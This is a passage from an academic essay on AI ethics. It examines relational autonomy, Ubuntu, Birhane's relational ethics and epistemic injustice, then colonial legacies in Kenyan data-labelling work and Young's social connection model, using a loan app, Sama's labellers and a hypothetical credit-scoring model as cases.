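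This implication invites paternalism. If Nadia's agreement doesn't count, someone else may decide for her, probably an official or a company with much more power than she has. Blocking the loan would leave her without a refrigerator or a say in the decision. Relational theorists can reply that a lack of autonomy is a reason to criticise the lender's terms, but doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere with the borrower. This reply works best for accounts like Oshana's, because the obvious response to a shortage of options is to add one. But a regulator who bans the app before another lender is available takes away Nadia's only option.

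### Kant and the power to refuse

Tiribelli describes the liberal idea of autonomy as "Kantian-inspired", but the guidelines took only part of Kant's theory. Onora O'Neill points out that Kant applied the word "autonomy" to principles that everyone could adopt, not to individuals who choose independently. She also argues that treating people as persons means leaving them genuinely able to refuse, and that the powerful can take away this ability by making an offer that a vulnerable person has to accept.

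In his political philosophy, Kant held that everyone has a right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as this is compatible with the same independence for all. Arthur Ripstein reads this as a right against domination. On his reading, people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree even if they are treated kindly, so the state must support the poor, who would otherwise depend on the goodwill of those with property. By the same reasoning, the lender has to make refusal possible, and the government must ensure that nobody's livelihood depends on one company's terms. Oshana's account leads to much the same demands.

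Lawmakers have also gone beyond the guidelines without giving up consent. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent is doubtful when a company insists on data it doesn't need for the contract. So the weakness of the autonomy principle in Nadia's case comes at least as much from a thin reading of consent as from Kant. But relational theorists also explain how people come to accept their own subordination, which a right against domination doesn't do.

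### Ubuntu

Even if Nadia chose freely, the 300 people in her phone would not have agreed to anything. Data about one person is often data about others, and this is where critics of the liberal principle most often turn to Ubuntu, a relational philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* translates the Zulu word as "being human" and reports that some scholars think it impossible to define. People usually sum up Ubuntu with the saying that a person is a person through other persons.

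The saying can be read as a description of how people develop, in which a baby becomes fully human through contact with others. It can also be read as a moral demand that people actively seek harmony with their community in order to count as full persons. *The Ubuntu Way*, on health research, treats the saying as a reason for researchers to respect a participant because she belongs to a community, rather than because she is a separate rational being. Indigenous traditions elsewhere, including Māori and Mapuche ethics, also have relational ideas of the person. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that AI ethics often overlooks Indigenous thought.

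Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in a paper that the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises. He argues that the harms of automated decisions are in essence violations of relational personhood. On this view, the worst feature of Nadia's app would be the threat to text her contacts, because it turns her friendships into security for a loan. A designer who accepted this would drop the contact list. If the lender had a good reason to use data about a group, the group would have to agree to it and oversee it together. Some writers propose a "data commons", in which people govern data cooperatively as a shared resource.

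Designers might also have to judge accuracy differently. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on medical AI in Africa, gives the example of a tool that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a proven treatment, but takes no account of family obligations, religion or whether the patient can keep to the treatment. Similarly, a loan model could predict perfectly that Nadia will repay without accounting for whom she'll have to borrow from to do it.

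Harmony can also burden people who disagree. If the market traders' association votes to share its members' data, Nadia may be no more able to refuse her neighbours than she was to refuse the lender. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, report that people have used Ubuntu to justify patriarchal, heteronormative and nationalist practices. They trace this to the 1980s, when Ubuntu became prominent as southern African countries moved to majority-Black rule. Politicians invoked a time before colonialism to reunite divided societies, which made older customs look like ideals. This history does not lessen the burden on women who live under these practices. A designer who relies on collective agreement therefore has to let individuals refuse as well, which brings back part of the liberal principle.

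Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, doubts that Ubuntu is clear or widespread enough to guide AI. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, examined the five African national AI strategies available in English, those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contained anything close to Ubuntu, in a list of key concepts that included people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but the word itself didn't appear. It does appear in the African Union's continental strategy of July 2024, but only in a statement that future guidelines should "respect" values such as Ubuntu. UNESCO's Recommendation has a clause on living in interconnected societies, which the drafters added to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism, according to one of them. Yilma finds that none of these documents explains what a developer should do differently.

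Yilma also notes that South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one, and infers that it may not be a living ethic even in southern Africa. The strategies only weakly support this inference. Government ministries in charge of digital affairs led the drafting of most of them, some using Western or UNESCO texts as models, and one would not expect to find Ubuntu in Egypt or Mauritius. The complaint about vagueness is more reasonable, although "fairness" was just as vague until people proposed ways to apply it.

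Supporters of Ubuntu have made a similar complaint. In Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh of the University of Cape Town writes that papers often set out a problem such as bias or data colonialism, introduce Ubuntu as a counterpoint, and praise care and solidarity, but stop before showing how any of this would change the analysis or the institutions. Nyamnjoh (2025) warned in a later seminar abstract that such uses risk tokenism. The essay gives no count of the papers that fit this pattern, but it identifies exceptions. One is work on consent and privacy, where moving from individual permission to collective responsibility leads to different rules about data. Another is by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal versions of Ubuntu and draw attention to women farmers displaced by mining and electronic waste. Nyamnjoh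 adds that even they say little about which policies should follow.

### Birhane's relational ethics

In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane draws on Ubuntu and several other sources for a broader relational ethics. These include Black feminist thought, especially Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between book learning and the wisdom people gain from living under oppression, and a branch of cognitive science on which people come to know things by engaging with one another. Birhane contrasts these sources with a rationalist outlook that she traces back through Newton and Descartes to Plato. Its ideal knower is a detached observer, and she thinks data scientists have inherited this ideal.

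Birhane's view leads to four commitments for designers. They should start from the people a system harms most, who are also best placed to recognise the harm. They should stop treating bias as a deviation from a single correct description that repairing a dataset could restore. They should prioritise understanding patterns over using them to predict. And they should recognise that sorting people changes society as well as describing it. If the lender's model showed that traders in Nadia's market often repay late, a designer who followed Birhane would find out why before lowering anyone's score. Perhaps the market floods every spring, in which case a later due date would help more than a better prediction. The designer would also ask who gains from the app, and whether anyone should build it.

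Birhane and Tiribelli disagree about how much AI can contribute to this understanding. Tiribelli hopes that software that finds patterns in huge amounts of data can reveal the relations of power behind a bias. Birhane replies, in effect, that machine learning finds correlations, not causes. The hospital study partly supports both views, since the data exposed the gap in spending on Black patients but couldn't establish its cause.

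In 2023, GRACE, a journal edited by Stanford students, published a debate on Birhane's paper. In it, St Johns's *Against Relationality* objects that "lived experience" is itself a Western idea, developed by the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. This objection is weak because Birhane openly uses Western sources. St Johns makes a better point about where the idea can lead. Ernst Jünger, who despised the Weimar Republic and its democracy, also praised inner experience, in his case that of war. Experiences also conflict. Some traders may be grateful to the app because nobody else would lend to them. Birhane would start with the people the app harms most, but identifying them requires comparing harms by a standard that doesn't come from any one person's experience.

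St Johns also accuses Birhane of rejecting statistics, even though statistics are needed to show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. This misreads Birhane, whose own evidence includes pedestrian-detection systems' higher error rates for dark-skinned people. She also says that the line between rational and relational approaches is fuzzy, and that she opposes final answers but does not endorse relativism. Still, she calls for the "supremacy of relationality", which a reader could fairly take as more than a request for context.

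In their defence of Birhane, Kwak and Stefflbauer compare her with analytic philosophers, such as Scanlon, who explain responsibility by what people owe one another. These philosophers presume that everyone has equal moral status, and so pay too little attention to unequal treatment. But their precise definitions of harm and responsibility are useful for writing policy, and Kwak and Stefflbauer would combine the two approaches. They think Birhane's ethics would be easy to put into practice, because web designers already adapt their sites for disabled users and could do the same for people at risk of algorithmic harm. This comparison partly works against them, because accessibility standards succeed by setting specific requirements, such as a text description for each image, and Birhane deliberately offers none.

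In *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, the editors Bayrau and Chinganga found Birhane largely persuasive but couldn't separate relational ethics from the rationality she criticises. As African scientists, they rely on Bayesian statistics in some settings and think as members of a community in others. They would add relational ethics to the curriculum and keep Rawls. That seems sensible, and it fits Nadia's case, where the damage to her friendships and her lack of a second lender are both reasons to object.

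### Being believed

A person's autonomy also depends on whether other people believe her. Suppose the lender fails to record one of Nadia's payments and her score drops. She complains, but the employee who reviews the case trusts the score over her because he assumes that market traders are careless with money. Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Human oversight, the third part of the usual autonomy principle, does little for Nadia if the reviewer doesn't believe her.

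Epistemic injustice wrongs someone as a knower, and Fricker's other main kind is hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women who were sexually harassed did before anyone had named sexual harassment. When the lender texts Nadia's sister about the debt, Nadia may feel that something is badly wrong but be able to describe it only as "I agreed to this". Kwak and Stefflbauer explain that people in politics, law, universities and journalism make most of the concepts a society shares, and that people with little power rarely enter these professions. A designer who took both kinds of injustice seriously would let borrowers submit evidence that can override a score and describe problems in their own words instead of choosing from the lender's list of complaints.

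In April 2026, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed a way to measure such wrongs. They define a deficit as the distance between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

Δ = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility she gets. If 90% of what Nadia tells the lender is true but the lender's staff act as though only 50% were, the deficit is 0.4. Quaresmini and colleagues use indices from economics to describe how credibility, or access to information, is spread across people. One is the Gini index, the average difference between two people's shares divided by twice the mean share.

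Such an index can reveal inequality that a comparison of group averages would miss. Suppose four women who dispute their scores each receive a credibility of 0.5, while two of four men receive 0.9 and the other two 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, but the Gini index is 0 for the women and 0.4 for the men. Researchers can also use the indices to track a system over time. Quaresmini and colleagues give the example of a professional network like LinkedIn, which might promote equally good posts by men and women at equal rates in every round. Because promotion brings attention and attention brings further promotion, a few people could still end up with most of the authority.

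An inequality index doesn't register a wrong that everyone suffers equally. If all four women are 90% reliable, the lender's staff wrong each of them, but their Gini index is 0. An auditor therefore has to look at the deficits too. The formula for hermeneutical injustice has a deeper problem, because it compares the concepts a person can use with those her society already has. Before anyone had named sexual harassment, the deficit would have been zero. Quaresmini and colleagues have a separate measure of people's exclusion from making shared concepts, which would catch part of this. They also accept that their proxies don't capture the whole wrong or explain what makes it wrong.

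The testimonial measure is also hard to use, because someone has to know how reliable Nadia is, and she and the lender disagree about that. The lender could start with the disputes that bank records later settled. If its staff had rejected far more true complaints from market traders than from salaried borrowers, the lender would have good evidence that they are less willing to believe traders.

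## Do the principles recognise colonial legacies?

Respect for autonomy did little for Nadia because she had only one lender to choose from. Many Kenyans who label data for foreign AI companies also have few alternatives, and some trace this to British rule. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports a speech that a woman called Angela gave at a labellers' meeting in Nairobi. She reminded her audience that Kenya was once under the Imperial British East Africa Company, and said they were working under companies again, including Apple and Meta, and were "at the bottom of the bottom". If she is right, anyone who examines only a labeller's contract will miss part of the injustice.

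### Colonial rule and coloniality

Under colonial rule, a foreign power governs a territory, takes its land and resources, exploits its people's labour and controls their institutions. Britain, for example, ruled Kenya from 1895 until 1963. Coloniality is the pattern of power that outlasts colonial rule, and it has no definite end date. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who introduced the term, identified it in control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

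Language is one colonial legacy. Britain no longer decides what Kenyan schools teach, but most secondary teaching is still in English, and WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) lists widespread English proficiency as one reason so many Kenyans have gone into data work. This legacy is partly a benefit, because English helps them earn a living, but it also prepares them for work that people elsewhere design and price.

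Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, brought the idea of coloniality to AI researchers. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. They argue that discussions of power in AI are incomplete without history, and divide the colonial patterns they find into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend the subordination of one social group and the privileges of another. One example is Huduma Namba, Kenya's biometric digital identity scheme. Kenya's Nubians descend from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to East Africa for their army. Colonial officials treated them as foreigners, and after independence Kenyan officials made them go through special vetting to get identity cards. If people need a card to register for the digital scheme, those without one may lose access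 to every service that depends on it. An auditor who compared error rates among registered users would miss this exclusion, because the people affected would not be in the data.

In algorithmic exploitation, companies and other institutions take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. Mohamed and colleagues include data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems in countries with weak laws. They report that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested campaign tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and that it meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. This sequence fits Nigeria better than Kenya, since the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory both came in 2016. Still, companies clearly have a reason to experiment where the law is weakest.

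Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. At the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they thought it did not represent their interests. All three accepted the G20's AI principles that year. The principles were presumably easier to accept because they were a non-binding list of values, not an agreement about who may hold a country's data.

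Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. The first is critical technical practice, an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, in which developers question their own assumptions while they build a system instead of adding an ethical review at the end. A team that needed labelled images, for instance, would ask who labels them, on what terms, and why the work is so cheap. The second is reverse tutelage, in which people at the centre of power learn from those outside it. For example, after users exposed the limits of a tool that scored online comments for toxicity, its developers improved later releases. The third is to build political communities based on solidarity instead of benevolence, by supporting groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African association of machine learning researchers.

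These tactics would change what researchers know and whom they work with. Only solidarity could do much to help a data labeller get higher pay, and only if researchers extended it to her union as well as to their own colleagues.

### Labelling data in Nairobi

AI companies need people to outline pedestrians in photographs, describe videos and rate chatbots' answers so that models can learn from the results. They often buy this work from outsourcing firms. Sama, headquartered in San Francisco, employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya in 2025, and its clients have included Microsoft, Walmart and Meta. It presents itself as an ethical employer, so it is a better test of the principles than a firm that openly ignores them.

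Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores employers against a list of labour standards. It found that Sama paid workers reliably, on time and above the legal minimum wage, and gave them written contracts that were generally clear. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. This was still below independent estimates of a living wage, which include the cost of feeding a worker's dependants, unlike Sama's own calculation.

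No worker had a permanent contract, even after several years. Sama "benched" people between contracts, so they waited without pay for a renewal that might never come. Some workers said fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Sama's written policy allowed workers to join a union, but the company recognised no independent workers' body.

Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten in 2025, down from five in 2023. In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only changes it could confirm, so the drop does not show that conditions got worse. Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, so they relied on documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers who volunteered and may have been unhappier than their colleagues.

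In April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026), Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to save the jobs, and said it was following Kenyan redundancy law. Some of its staff had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses.

During the layoffs, WageIndicator and a Kenyan workers' group, the Data Labelers Association, surveyed 57 volunteers from across the industry. In the previous month, the men had earned an average of 26,107 shillings from their main employer or platform and the women 21,850, not adjusted for hours worked. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of their living and working costs. The sample is too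 small to describe the whole industry, but the results are consistent with Fairwork's conclusion that legal pay can still be too low to live on. Edwin Mwaura, a labeller with eight years' experience, said that employers in other fields saw no value in what he had learned.

Most of the best-known lawsuits concern content moderators, who remove violent and sexual material from social media. Sama gave up that work in March 2023, so the moderators' trauma is weak evidence about people who label street scenes. The dispute continues, however, and Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Some labelling is also distressing. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, now an official of the Data Labelers Association, who had spent eight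 hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

These jobs also have defenders. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) put outsourcing employment in Kenya at about 35,000 and cited a consultancy's forecast that it could reach 100,000 within three or four years. For many young Kenyans, the realistic alternative to a labelling job is a worse job or none.

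### Four principles and one contract

One worker Fairwork interviewed, whom it calls Faith, was 26 and labelled images for Sama on a contract that came up for renewal every six months. Her contract may have been lawful and clear, and she may have signed it willingly.

A fairness metric compares the people a model makes predictions about, and Faith is not one of them. A model that learned from her labels could detect pedestrians of every skin colour equally well, whatever she earned. Read more broadly, fairness would require Sama to pay her as much as a man for the same work, and Fairwork takes it to require a living wage too. So part of the problem is vague wording, which Fairwork has shown how to fix. But its ten points mainly concern how an employer treats its staff, and they don't settle how Meta and Sama should divide the value of Faith's work.

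That division matters because Sama cannot set wages freely. Doubling the lowest salary for all 1,108 redundant workers would have cost about $3.2 million a year, which Meta could easily afford. If Sama had paid it alone, a cheaper competitor might have taken the contract. Fairwork has responded with a certificate for client companies that write its standards into their supplier contracts.

If autonomy means consent, Sama met the principle when Faith signed. She told Fairwork that workers who raised concerns about pay or hours were told they could quit, and that managers reminded them how many others wanted the job. We learn much more by asking O'Neill's question, whether a person is genuinely able to refuse. An answer would have to take account of the bench. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* explains that benched moderators remain on call, which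 in effect stops them from taking other work. Paying them while they wait would give them more freedom to refuse bad terms. But answering O'Neill's question can establish that Faith has few alternatives without explaining why. One reason is that Meta can move its work to another country, while immigration law makes it very hard for Faith to follow the work to California.

Non-maleficence covers exhaustion, unpaid overtime and disturbing images, and it supports the labellers' demands for rest breaks and counselling. It is less useful against low pay, because an assessor who compares Faith's life with and without the job will probably conclude that she gains from it. By the same comparison, Meta harmed over a thousand people when it left, yet few would say that a company must renew every contract. The principle is a good reason for long notice and severance pay, but it cannot settle whether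 so many people should have depended on one foreign client for their livelihoods.

Transparency could help more if it covered working conditions as well as models and data, to which AI guidelines mostly apply it. The Data Labelers Association wants to end the strict non-disclosure agreements that keep its members from describing their work. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights. If it also published the wages they pay and the results of its checks, labellers could find out whether the subcontractors follow those rules. Publishing wages would still not explain why so many people are willing to accept a salary of $238 a month.

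### How the past persists

Part of that explanation is that the colonial government gave much of Kenya's best farmland to British settlers and taxed Africans in cash, which pushed many of them to work for wages on settlers' farms. From about 1920, African men had to carry a document, the *kipande*, in which employers recorded their jobs, so that the police could catch anyone who left without permission. These measures kept wages low by taking away workers' alternatives. They ended long before image labelling for computers began, so a critic has to explain how they can still matter.

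In *Injustice and the Reproduction of History* (2019), the political theorist Alasia Nuti distinguishes a past wrong that has only left effects behind from a "historical-structural injustice", which began in the past and which people still reproduce in a different form, even though the original seems to be over. Her main case is the position of women. English law, for instance, no longer gives a husband his wife's earnings, but many families and employers still expect women to do most of the unpaid care, and women's lower pay maintains some of their old dependence on their husbands.

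By Nuti's standard, Faith's contract is part of a colonial injustice only if something keeps workers' alternatives few now, and a history of land seizure is not enough. Competition for foreign clients is a plausible cause. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs* describes an industry that depends on foreign demand and competes with many other developing countries. Governments therefore have a reason to offer clients cheap and undemanding labour. According to Fairwork, Kenya's parliament was considering a bill in 2025 that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for violations of labour and human rights. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments in the Global South are giving their workers' labour away without fighting for protections.

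*Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017), by Catherine Lu, offers a reason to call an injustice colonial even when an African parliament would be passing the law. Lu argues that colonial injustice was never just a wrong by one nation against another, because international law allowed conquest and colonisers used inequalities within the societies they ruled. When the Japanese army forced Korean women into sexual slavery, for example, Korean recruiters took part, and poverty and the low status of daughters made girls easier to take. As with the murder of Mary Johns, Lu wants reform of the structures as well as redress from the wrongdoers.

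In 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million to settle the claims of more than 5,000 Kenyans over torture and other abuse by colonial officials in the 1950s. The claimants deserved the money, but it did not change the terms on which young Kenyans look for work. Lu's account also covers Kenyan politicians and employers who help maintain an unjust order they did not create.

### Equal treatment as assimilation

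In settler societies, even a perfectly fair decision can be part of the colonial pattern. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) distinguishes two ways computer scientists use the word "bias". They may mean that a model is inaccurate, which better data may correct, or that its results are undesirable. A promise to remove undesirable results doesn't specify what should replace them, so Zajko wants developers to name the structure that produces an inequality and the goal they are working towards.

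In Canada, he argues, the structure is settler colonialism, which is organised around control of land and the elimination of Indigenous peoples as distinct societies. Biased decisions are a relatively minor part of it. The state took land, set out to destroy Indigenous cultures and provided Indigenous people with worse schools and health care. Indigenous children are now much more likely than other children to grow up in poverty or foster care.

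Suppose a Canadian agency uses an algorithm to decide which children to take from their parents, and the algorithm treats Indigenous and other families in the same circumstances alike. This would end one kind of discrimination, but if the algorithm counts poverty as a sign of risk, the agency will still remove Indigenous children more often, and may place many of them with families who don't share their language. Taking children away was one of the main ways Canada tried to destroy Indigenous cultures, so an unbiased algorithm could continue that policy.

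Zajko adds that treating everyone alike as Canadian citizens can amount to assimilation. It assumes that Indigenous people want an equal place in Canada's institutions, when many want their own. A 2019 Canadian law partly addresses this by affirming that Indigenous peoples have authority over their own child and family services, which neither a fairness metric nor a better target variable could have done.

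Zajko's argument is a stronger objection to identical treatment than to equality. The United Nations declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples, adopted in 2007, combines freedom from discrimination with self-determination, and a defender of equal rights can accept both. Zajko asks what AI that supported Indigenous sovereignty would look like, but says little in answer. His argument also does not apply directly to Sama's labellers, who mostly want better terms from their existing employers and state.

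### Mapuche and Māori ethics

In her 2026 article, Tiribelli questions what the principles assume a person is. She argues that AI ethics initiatives that describe themselves as "for people" fail by their own standard, because they rely mainly on Western ideas of personhood and of what it means for someone's identity to flourish. She compares these ideas with Ubuntu and with the ethics of the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina and the Māori of New Zealand. In her view, the relational values central to all three are largely missing from the mainstream principles, and current ways of designing and using AI undermine them. She considers this unjust in itself, and calls the destruction of a people's ways of knowing "epistemicide".

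Az Mapu, the Mapuche system of norms, concerns balance among people, the land and other living things. *Tikanga Māori as a Relational Framework for Cultural Change* (Gray and Smith, 2026) describes *tikanga* as the Māori system of values, principles and practices, and also stresses relationships. Two of the best-known Māori ideas are *whakapapa*, the genealogy that connects people to their ancestors and to the land, and *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

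In an invented case, a company wants to train a speech model on recordings of Māori elders telling traditional stories. Under the usual principles, it would ask each elder for consent, remove names to protect privacy, and check that the model understood every dialect equally well. But if a story belongs to a whole tribe, no single elder can consent to its use. Removing the names could also do harm, because a story may draw its authority from the line of people who passed it down. A Mapuche community might object to the company using river water to cool its computers, and regard the damage to the river as a wrong even if nobody downstream ran short of water.

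Tiribelli would keep Western ethics and combine it with Indigenous knowledge. She proposes Two-Eyed Seeing, an approach that the Mi'kmaw elder Albert Marshall developed in eastern Canada. People learn to see the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and the strengths of Western knowledge with the other, and to use both together. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has taken a similar approach. It used modern machine learning to build speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings made by its own community, and it keeps control of the data under a licence based on kaitiakitanga (guardianship).

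Two-Eyed Seeing is harder to apply when the two traditions conflict. If one requires the company to remove the elders' names and the other requires it to keep them, whoever is paying will probably decide. Cunningham (2026), in *He Tikanga Rangahau, He Tino Rangatiratanga*, argues that researchers should hold findings from the Māori world and from biomedicine in tension instead of merging them into one account. Two-Eyed Seeing is compatible with this as long as both views stay distinct, but the single global AI framework that Tiribelli also wants would create pressure to merge them.

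Some Indigenous experts distrust such comparisons. *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (2024) drew on kaitiakitanga and on hózhó, a Navajo idea of harmony and balance. Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Indigenous data, told Mongabay (2026) that treating the two concepts as equivalent units was "itself a methodological expression of colonialism". Taiuru was not discussing Tiribelli's comparison, but it runs a similar risk because it groups peoples from three continents by their contrast with the West.

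### Is "colonial" the right word?

People now use the word "colonialism" very widely. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* describes firms that manage Kenyan labellers through WhatsApp groups and post daily performance rankings. Kinyua called this the absolute peak of digital colonialism, though China never ruled Kenya. An economist could explain the labellers' position more simply, as a market with many job-seekers, few buyers and work that can easily move. Such a position also doesn't require a colonial past. Mohamed and colleagues mention that prisoners sometimes label data, and a well-known case was in Finland. Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years, is poorer than Kenya, and a labelling contract there could be just as one-sided.

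Defenders of the term can reply that a Chinese firm may profit from a weakness that British rule helped to create, but this claim needs evidence. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many labellers live in former colonies, which proves little because most of the world's poor do too. Ordinary market power seems to explain most of what is wrong with Faith's contract, while colonial history explains part of how the market became so unequal. That history matters more for the Nubians and for Indigenous families in Canada, because without it one cannot understand the wrong done to them or how to put it right.

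The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a deeper objection. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022) he distinguishes political independence, which he supports, from the demand that formerly colonised people give up ideas and institutions because of their colonial origin. He thinks people who make this demand confuse where an idea came from with whom it belongs to. He also thinks they slight the many Africans who examined ideas such as constitutional government, found them good and made them their own, and that they draw attention away from what African rulers have done since independence.

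Táíwò's objection applies to some decolonial views of AI more than others. It is strongest against one that Mohamed and colleagues describe, which rejects imitation of the West. They connect this view with the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted to replace English as the unquestioned language of teaching. They also describe a view that keeps existing knowledge and adds to it, and they warn against simple oppositions such as "the West and the rest". Tiribelli's contrast between Western and Indigenous ethics is more open to the objection, although Two-Eyed Seeing softens the contrast. The labellers themselves ask for employment contracts, fair pay, rest breaks and freedom of association, and it would be strange to dismiss these demands as too Western.

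Anti-colonial movements have also made good use of universal rights. Ho Chi Minh quoted the American and French declarations of rights when he proclaimed Vietnam's independence in 1945. Britain, France and Belgium tried to keep a planned human rights treaty from applying automatically to their colonies, and delegates from newly independent countries helped to defeat the attempt. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that foreign domination of a people denied fundamental human rights. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that these movements cared much more about self-determination than about individual rights. Even if he is right, the colonial powers saw universal rights as a threat, which is hard to explain if such rights served only the West.

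In a current case in Nairobi, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray, which they say led to the murder of one petitioner's father. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Meta argued it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. The petitioners relied on the bill of rights in Kenya's constitution. The High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case, but the court has not yet decided whether Meta violated anyone's rights.

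## Who is responsible when no one broke a rule?

The court in Nairobi can order Meta to pay compensation only if it finds that the company violated somebody's rights. A violation would be much harder to show in the case of Faith's salary, which was above the legal minimum. Young calls the court's approach the liability model of responsibility. It usually requires showing that people caused a harm, acted voluntarily and knew enough about their actions. Young also includes strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm that it neither intended nor could prevent. In both cases the main aim is to punish someone or obtain compensation for something that has already happened, and finding one suspect guilty usually clears the others.

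Young thinks no legal system could do without the liability model. She would use it against banks that refuse to lend in whole neighbourhoods, for example, and landlords who neglect their buildings. But it can't be used to assign blame for the shortage of cheap homes in Sandy's city, because nobody can work out whose action caused which part. The model also relies on defining a wrong as a departure from normal conditions that are assumed to be acceptable, and in Sandy's city those conditions were the problem.

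In Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who takes part in an unjust process is responsible for changing it, including its victims. This responsibility concerns the future. People may need to study the past to understand how the process works, but not to find a culprit. They can meet the responsibility only by acting with others, for instance by campaigning for a new law, though Young leaves them a good deal of freedom to decide how.

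Young developed the model with the clothing trade in mind. In one supply chain she describes, J.C. Penney buys from an American importer, which passes the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a contractor, who divides the work among factories, and some of the sewing goes to people working at home. The companies at the top often have no legal responsibility for conditions at the bottom, and many of the small firms there are too close to insolvency to improve them. Companies build and sell AI systems through similar chains.

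### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

A shared responsibility is not much use until people know what to do about it. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* divides Young's answer into two principles. People have this responsibility if and only if they take part in the unjust process (the "limiting principle"), and what they should do depends roughly on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability (the "allocative principle").

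Power is influence over the process. Nobody can respond to every injustice, so Young advises people to concentrate on the ones they can do most about. Privilege is what people gain from the process. Those who gain should do more, even if they are not to blame, because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. Some of them, like the well-off home buyers in Sandy's city, have little power. Interest is what people stand to gain or lose from change. Victims have the greatest interest in change and often understand the problem best, so Young wants them to have particular influence over reform. Collective ability is access to an organisation whose members can already act together, such as a union or a church.

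In a hypothetical case, a software company sells 30 banks a model that predicts which borrowers will default. An engineer trained it on past loans, and a product manager decided, after talking to the banks, that it should predict defaults within a year. The model gives low scores to people who move house often and whose pay varies from week to week, most of whom are tenants with insecure jobs. One bank charges 8% interest to people with high scores and 25% to people with low scores. As the model predicts, 15 of every 100 people with low scores default. The regulator has confirmed that the model is accurate and doesn't use race or sex.

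Nobody has noticed that the high interest rate causes some of the defaults. The table shows what would happen to 100 borrowers with low scores at three interest rates if each borrowed $1,000 for a year and those who defaulted repaid nothing.

| Interest rate | Defaults | Interest from the other borrowers | Lost on defaults | Bank's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | $21,250 | $15,000 | $6,250 gain |
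| 15% | 11 | $13,350 | $11,000 | $2,350 gain |
| 8% | 9 | $7,280 | $9,000 | $1,720 loss |

Each default also goes into the data for the next version of the model, which keeps the scores of similar people low.

The engineer has a good salary and some power, since she understands the model better than anyone, but she can't set interest rates. On Young's account, she should find out whether the rates affect defaults and raise the question with her colleagues, whose support would make it harder to ignore. The product manager has more power, because he decides what the model predicts and knows people at all 30 banks. He could ask them to try a lower rate on some loans, and his company could make such a trial a condition of sale.

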